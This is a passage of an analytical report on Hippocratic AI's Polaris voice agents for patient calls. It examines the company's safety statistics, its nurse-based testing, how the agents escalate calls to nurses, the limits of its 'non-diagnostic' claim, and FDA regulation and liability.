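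The paper gives neither a count nor an interval for Polaris 4's safety results. The company's total number of test calls rose by about 193,000 between March 2025 and April 2026. If all of those calls had tested Polaris 4 and none had contained a severe error, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be one in 64,000, or about 155 in 10 million calls.

These are upper limits, and the real numbers could be far lower, especially since many patient calls involve no medical advice. But the limits hold only if the test calls resemble patient calls and the testers notice every severe error. Using all 775,000 test calls as *n* would lower the limit to about one in 258,000, but this would be invalid because the total includes versions in which testers found severe errors. On its home page, Hippocratic AI gives Polaris 6 a score of 99.90%, the same as Polaris 4 a year before, so the test no longer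 registers whatever improvement there has been.

The home page's claim of "zero" incidents of harm needs a different kind of evidence, because someone has to trace a patient's injury back to a phone call. The company's retrospective reviews use transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports. A patient who hangs up, takes the wrong dose and goes to a hospital that isn't a customer might not appear in any of them as a case of harm.

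### The company's case for its tests

Hippocratic AI defends its evidence mainly by contrasting it with rivals' benchmarks. On its *Built For Trust* page, the company says it tests "what an agent actually says to a patient". Bhimani (2025), in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a company post about the preprint, makes the same argument against developers who rely on the quality of their training data. He argues that a company has to check the advice because good data doesn't guarantee good advice.

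Mukherjee and colleagues make the most detailed case that written benchmarks don't show whether a model can handle patient calls. Benchmark questions are clean text with one right answer, whereas patients on the phone may mumble, answer indirectly, switch languages or have the television on. To show how common mishearing is, they cite a study in which a leading commercial speech recognizer had a word error rate of 86% on patients' utterances of under five words, compared with 37% on utterances of more than eleven. So a model could pass any written exam and still misunderstand a patient's "no". They add that healthcare AI evaluations typically involve hundreds of interactions, while theirs involved hundreds of thousands.

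People outside the company share much of this view. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), compares judging a medical model by exam results to judging a driver by the written test. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models in Healthcare* summarizes a review of 519 evaluations, which found that only 5% used real patient data. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) warns that the risks of chatbots grow as conversations get longer, which is a reason to test whole calls.

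The argument works well against exam scores, because listening to what an agent tells a caller is a better test than asking it multiple-choice questions. Few developers can have done this hundreds of thousands of times. But the argument also counts against acted calls, because a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and what to call them, and patients often don't, as Mahon pointed out. The main reason for using nurses is that they are better at noticing bad advice. Hippocratic AI replies that its live calls confirm the results of its simulated ones, but the page has no figures for the comparison.

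The choice of rival system has also weakened the company's case. In the 2026 paper, Polaris 4 has an error rate of 0.01% on medicines, and GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, has 10.9%. Mukherjee and colleagues chose GPT-4o because so many voice agents were built on it. This makes it a fair guide to what a hospital might otherwise have bought, but a poor guide to what general models could do by April 2026. Mukherjee and colleagues do compare Polaris with newer models on empathy, and note that the best of them took 2 to 22 seconds to begin a reply, too long for a phone call.

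The company's next round of tests was better. Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* compares the system with newer and faster rivals, including GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and explains how the company built its answer key. To test whether the system recognizes urgent symptoms, three nurses each labelled 3,400 transcripts of patient calls, and a senior clinician decided the cases where they disagreed too much. Polaris 5.0 scored 99.75%, with an interval of 99.54% to 99.87%. Readers can see both the sample size and the uncertainty for this score, but not for the 99.9%.

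Scores for different versions may not be directly comparable. According to Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0*, the drug-safety score rose from 87.19% in Polaris 4.0 to 99.95% in 5.0. That rise is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% error rate on medicines in the 2026 paper. The benchmark probably tested only the main model of Polaris 4.0, without its specialists, but the full system of Polaris 5.0. If so, much of the gain comes from including the specialists in the test.

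### Testing by someone else

*The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of data, tasks and metrics can make medical AI look more useful than it is, and asks developers to be open about their experiments. The letter is about the field in general. The doubts about Polaris's human baseline and missing call counts come from comparing the company's own documents, and no named critic has raised them.

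Those documents all come from Hippocratic AI, the only affiliation on both Polaris papers. In Shah's words, the company tested its product by "hiring" the clinicians. The company therefore chose the cases, the testers, the reviewers and the figures to publish. This is normal for early testing and doesn't mean that anyone graded dishonestly. The 2026 paper has a section called "External Validation", but it describes the company's own deployments with health plans, contains no scores, and cites the company's RWE-LLM preprint as its source.

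The testers also knew what they were grading. This could bias the scores in either direction, since a nurse might be lenient towards the company paying her or harsh towards a machine that could take her job. Blind grading removes this problem and is practical. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which tested a different system, clinicians rated conversations from two versions of an AI agent without knowing which version had produced them. They judged 93.7% of sessions with the new agent and 96.4% of those with the control medically safe at every step, a difference that was not statistically significant. These percentages can't be compared with Polaris's because the clinicians used a different scale.

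In a similar test of Polaris, nurses and the agent would make the same kinds of calls, and graders would work from transcripts so that they couldn't identify the caller by voice. Both sets of errors would go through the same review, and someone outside the company would choose the calls and publish the error counts. About 30,000 calls without a severe error would put the rate below one in 10,000. That is roughly four calls for each of the 7,700 clinicians who have already tested the system.

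## Non-diagnostic scope, human oversight and liability

Doubts about these scores would matter less if the agents did only low-risk work and a person took over whenever a call became risky. Shah set the first limit in 2023, before the company had launched anything, when he told MedCity News that it would not let customers even try to use its models for diagnosis. "I don't think it's safe, honestly," he said. The summary of Mukherjee's conference talk describes the work as "non-diagnostic, patient-facing" conversation with safety guardrails.

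Mukherjee and colleagues make the case most fully in the 2024 Polaris paper, where they want the agents to hold conversations that are "neither diagnostic, nor directed to clinical decision making". One of the three main safeguards the paper describes is a set of guardrails that "bring in a human supervisor when necessary".

Hippocratic AI has since added firmer exclusions. According to its *Built For Trust* page, the agents don't handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two. A hospital can apply those rules by checking a patient's record, but it can't tell from the record whether a call will stay non-diagnostic, because that depends on what the patient says.

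### Shoes, Advil and miso soup

When a heart-failure patient says their shoes no longer fit, the agent is supposed to recognize a sign that the disease is getting worse. The company can fairly say that this isn't diagnosis in the usual sense, because a doctor has already found the heart failure and, if the agent reports the swelling, a clinician decides what to do about it. But the agent still has to infer a hidden cause from a sign, and a patient may go untreated if it gets this wrong. If a patient with no known heart disease makes the same remark on a call about a colonoscopy, the agent must either let it pass or treat it as a possible sign of an illness that no doctor has found.

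The Advil example is closer to treatment. A test patient with high blood pressure mentions taking Advil for headaches. Polaris replies that the drug can raise blood pressure and that "it's best to steer clear of it". It diagnoses no new illness, but it tells the patient to stop taking a medicine. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that such advice comes from drug labels or physician-approved tables. The agent therefore only matches a drug to a condition on the patient's record, much as a warning on the packet does.

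That is a better defense of the rule than of the conversation. Polaris then asks whether the patient has been using Advil for any particular pain, although the patient has just mentioned headaches, which can occasionally be a warning sign in someone with high blood pressure. The paper also faults GPT-4 for asking only about dose and frequency in the same test, even though GPT-4 stayed further from treatment advice by doing so.

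In another example, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and suggests that last night's miso soup caused it. The specialist models flag both numbers as high and instruct the main model to promise to inform the care team. The main model does so, but first says that salty food such as miso soup can cause a temporary rise. This is true and may well explain the reading, but it also gives the patient a reassuring theory about an abnormal result, which neither specialist model's instructions called for.

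These examples support a narrower claim than "non-diagnostic". The agents don't look for new diseases or choose prescriptions, but they interpret symptoms and readings, and sometimes advise patients on what to take. Mukherjee and colleagues list "clinical assessment" among the tasks they trained the main model to do. This is close to Castillo's point that every contact between a nurse and a patient includes an assessment.

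### How the software decides to call a nurse

Since the agents can't avoid interpreting symptoms, much depends on how well they pass the serious ones on. In the 2024 design, three models share this job:

1. A detector reads every turn of the conversation for symptoms that might need a person. It should ignore a patient who calls a problem at work "a pain in the neck" and react to one whose neck really hurts.
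2. When the detector finds a symptom, the system inserts a set of prepared follow-up questions into the main model's prompt. The main model asks them, while a state model tracks whether the patient has given all the necessary information.
3. An evaluator then decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse or let the main model continue with the script.

Other specialists can also start the process, for instance when a patient reports a blood pressure of 190 or an overdose. Nurses played patients with particular symptoms to train the three models. They then marked the turn where the symptom came up, the turn where the agent had enough information, and whether the call needed a human.

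Parikh argued for the constellation on the grounds that a specialist model can catch what the main model misses. The three escalation models each depend on the one before, so they don't back each other up in this way. If the detector misses a symptom, the patient never gets the follow-up questions and the evaluator has nothing to evaluate. If each model were right 99% of the time, independently, all three would be right about 97% of the time. The real system may do better, since the detector could still catch a missed symptom if the patient mentions it again.

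### A human in the loop or on it

"Human oversight" can mean two different arrangements. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) distinguish a human in the loop, who checks the software's output and takes the final action, from a human on the loop, who monitors autonomous software and takes over difficult cases. They compare the human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office.

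Polaris uses human-on-the-loop oversight, so no nurse approves the agent's sentences before the patient hears them. The software selects which calls a nurse takes over. When it flags a call for review within 24 hours, the reviewer may not see it until after the patient has hung up. Someone can still call back, but the patient may already have acted on bad advice.

Goodman and Morgan, writing about medical AI in general, worry that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams, and that companies have little incentive to train it to be cautious. Hippocratic AI has at least built a component to recognize when to ask for help. In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues report an escalation error rate of 7.4% for the main model alone and 0.07% for the full constellation. The main model's rate supports the worry about asking for help, but the constellation's rate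 suggests that a developer can greatly reduce such errors.

Goodman and Morgan also warn that information gets lost when software hands a patient over. Polaris writes a summary for the care team, and the 2024 paper includes one for a man with chronic kidney disease. The summary lists Advil among his six medicines, with a note that he takes it for occasional headaches. The same paper gives Advil as an example of a drug that patients with a moderately advanced stage of this disease should avoid. The summary doesn't give the man's stage, and the note doesn't include a warning, so a busy nurse would have to notice the problem herself.

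### Fewer escalations

Mukherjee and colleagues report that escalations to humans fell from 3.40% of connected calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August, and immediate transfers from 1.22% to 0.26%. In their table, the higher rates are for Polaris 3 and the lower ones for Polaris 4.

| Per 100,000 connected calls | Polaris 3, June 2025 | Polaris 4, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All escalations | 3,400 | 770 |
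| Immediate transfers | 1,220 | 260 |
| Marked for review within 24 hours | 2,180 | 510 |
| Escalation errors, if the published rate covers all calls | 320 | 70 |

According to the paper, the specialist models now ask better follow-up questions, so the system sends staff fewer needless calls, which might otherwise overwhelm them. That would improve safety as well as cut costs, because nurses who get too many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. But the number of calls would fall in the same way if the system had just become less sensitive. If the kinds of call stayed the same and Polaris 4 missed nothing, at least 79% of June's immediate transfers were unnecessary.

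Escalations fell by 2,630 per 100,000 calls. This is hard to reconcile with the published error rate for Polaris 3, which allows for only 320 escalation errors of any kind in that many calls. There are at least three possible explanations. The company may not count a needless escalation as an error, the error rate may cover something other than all calls, or the mix of calls may have shifted towards work such as booking appointments, which seldom needs a nurse.

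If needless escalations don't count as errors, most of the 70 errors would be missed escalations. In the worst case, all 70 patients needed an immediate transfer and didn't get one, while all 260 transfers were justified. The system would then have missed about one in five patients who needed a nurse immediately.

The true number is probably lower. The paper doesn't give the denominator for its error rates, but the main model's 7.4% is more than twice the share of calls that either version escalated. If it were a share of all calls, most of the errors would have to be false alarms. It makes more sense as a share of the calls in which a possible symptom came up, in which case 0.07% would mean fewer than 70 errors per 100,000 calls overall, perhaps far fewer.

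It does grade every one of these errors as "no harm". A reviewer with a transcript can judge that an unreported symptom was trivial, but can't tell from it what happened to the patient after the call. The company could settle much of this by extending a check it already uses, in which human reviewers went through a random 2.5% of all production calls to see how accurately Polaris fills in forms. If nurses read a similar sample of calls that the system had not escalated, and someone followed up the doubtful cases, the company could publish a rate of missed escalations.

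### When the software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether a product counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use. *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use in drug, device clinical trials*, a guide from the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the legal definition, which covers products intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to treat or prevent disease. Scheduling and billing software generally falls outside it, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), so an agent that only books appointments probably needs no clearance.

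The heart-failure call is harder to classify as non-diagnostic because its script asks about breathlessness, swelling and sudden weight gain. Hogan Lovells notes that the FDA typically treats screening for a disease, or even for a symptom, as part of diagnosis. The label "non-diagnostic" doesn't settle whether a product is regulated, either. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that draws on users' medical records, as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues in response that a manufacturer's claims about intended use aren't enough to escape regulation.

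Escalation may even weaken the company's position. Innolitics' *Is my software a medical device?* describes a mental-health platform that wanted to scan users' messages for signs that they might harm themselves or others. Such a feature arguably detects a condition, and a regulator in another country had already treated it as a diagnostic device. The same argument could be made about Polaris's symptom detector. The company could hardly remove the detector to avoid regulation, because that would make the agents more dangerous.

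Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians, which the FDA calls "Non-Device CDS" (clinical decision support). According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must, among other things, make its recommendations to a healthcare provider who can independently review the basis for them. A tool that showed the Advil warning on a nurse's screen might qualify. An agent that gives the warning straight to a patient doesn't plainly fit, because no provider reviews it first.

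The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on January 6, 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Goodman and Morgan expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics unvetted as a result, while Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The change seems to matter little for Hippocratic AI's calls, since it concerns how specific the advice to a clinician may be.

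A later FDA discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), is more relevant, though it has no legal force. The agency took comments on it until October 19. The FDA paper's approach would judge risk by both the clinical significance of what a device does and the device's autonomy, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hippocratic AI's defence addresses clinical significance, but its agents are highly autonomous. The FDA paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation.

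Hippocratic AI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it considers its agents medical devices. Its *Built For Trust* page mentions privacy and security certifications but not the FDA. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced in May that it had hired Avik Ray, a physician and data scientist, to lead its "FDA regulatory strategy". The press release still called the agents non-diagnostic. The company's job advertisement from around the same time, *Head of Regulatory Affairs*, lists FDA submissions for "AI-driven SaMD products" (software as a medical device) among the duties. The advertisement also describes the company's system as the only one that can hold "safe, autonomous, clinical conversations with patients".

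The company therefore seems to expect that some of its products will need clearance, though this doesn't show that its current agents need it. Another company, UpDoc, received FDA clearance in December 2025 for what it describes as the first medical-device software to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

### Who answers for a bad call

Suppose an agent fails to react when a heart-failure patient says her shoes don't fit, and a week later she is in intensive care. She could try to hold the hospital, the company or a clinician responsible.

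The hospital is the most likely target of a lawsuit, because it owes the patient a duty of care and chose to have software make the call. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states healthcare providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him on "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for agents.

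The patient could sue the company, arguing that the product was defective or that its makers were negligent. Her lawyers could cite the 2024 paper, which gives the remark about shoes as an example of what the agent should understand. Courts are only beginning to consider whether such claims can succeed against conversational software. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, as the first test of whether product liability and newly enacted state laws on licensing and AI disclosure can apply to a chatbot's design. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a pastor, says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Unlike the imagined patient, he used the software directly, with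 no hospital in between.

The case against an individual clinician looks weakest. A nurse can hardly be negligent about a call the software never sent her. She might be negligent if the software marked the call for review and she didn't read it, and so might a physician who approved a reference table with the wrong dose limit. According to Tanner, the American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. For a missed symptom, that would often be Hippocratic AI, which builds the detector and has the data on its errors. It might be the hospital if the mistake was deciding to use the agent on patients who were too ill for it.

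The rules on liability may change. Anderson says Utah is considering shared liability, and he sees an early sign of the change in Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in the state and has taken out malpractice insurance.

There is no known lawsuit against Hippocratic AI over harm to a patient, and no known regulatory action against it. In 2023, a startup already called Hippocratic AI sued Shah and his company, which was then incorporated as Health GPT, over the name. The startup had rejected Shah's offer for its web domain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hippocratic AI Accuses Health GPT Founder of Stealing Trademark* (2023). The case ended about ten weeks later, as the docket on PacerMonitor (2023) shows.

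A regulator can also act on a company's advertising before anyone is hurt. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious false statements) of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figures in its marketing.

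The settlement binds only Pieces and is not a court ruling on what other companies may claim. But under similar terms, Hippocratic AI would have to explain what its 99.9% and 0.07% are percentages of.
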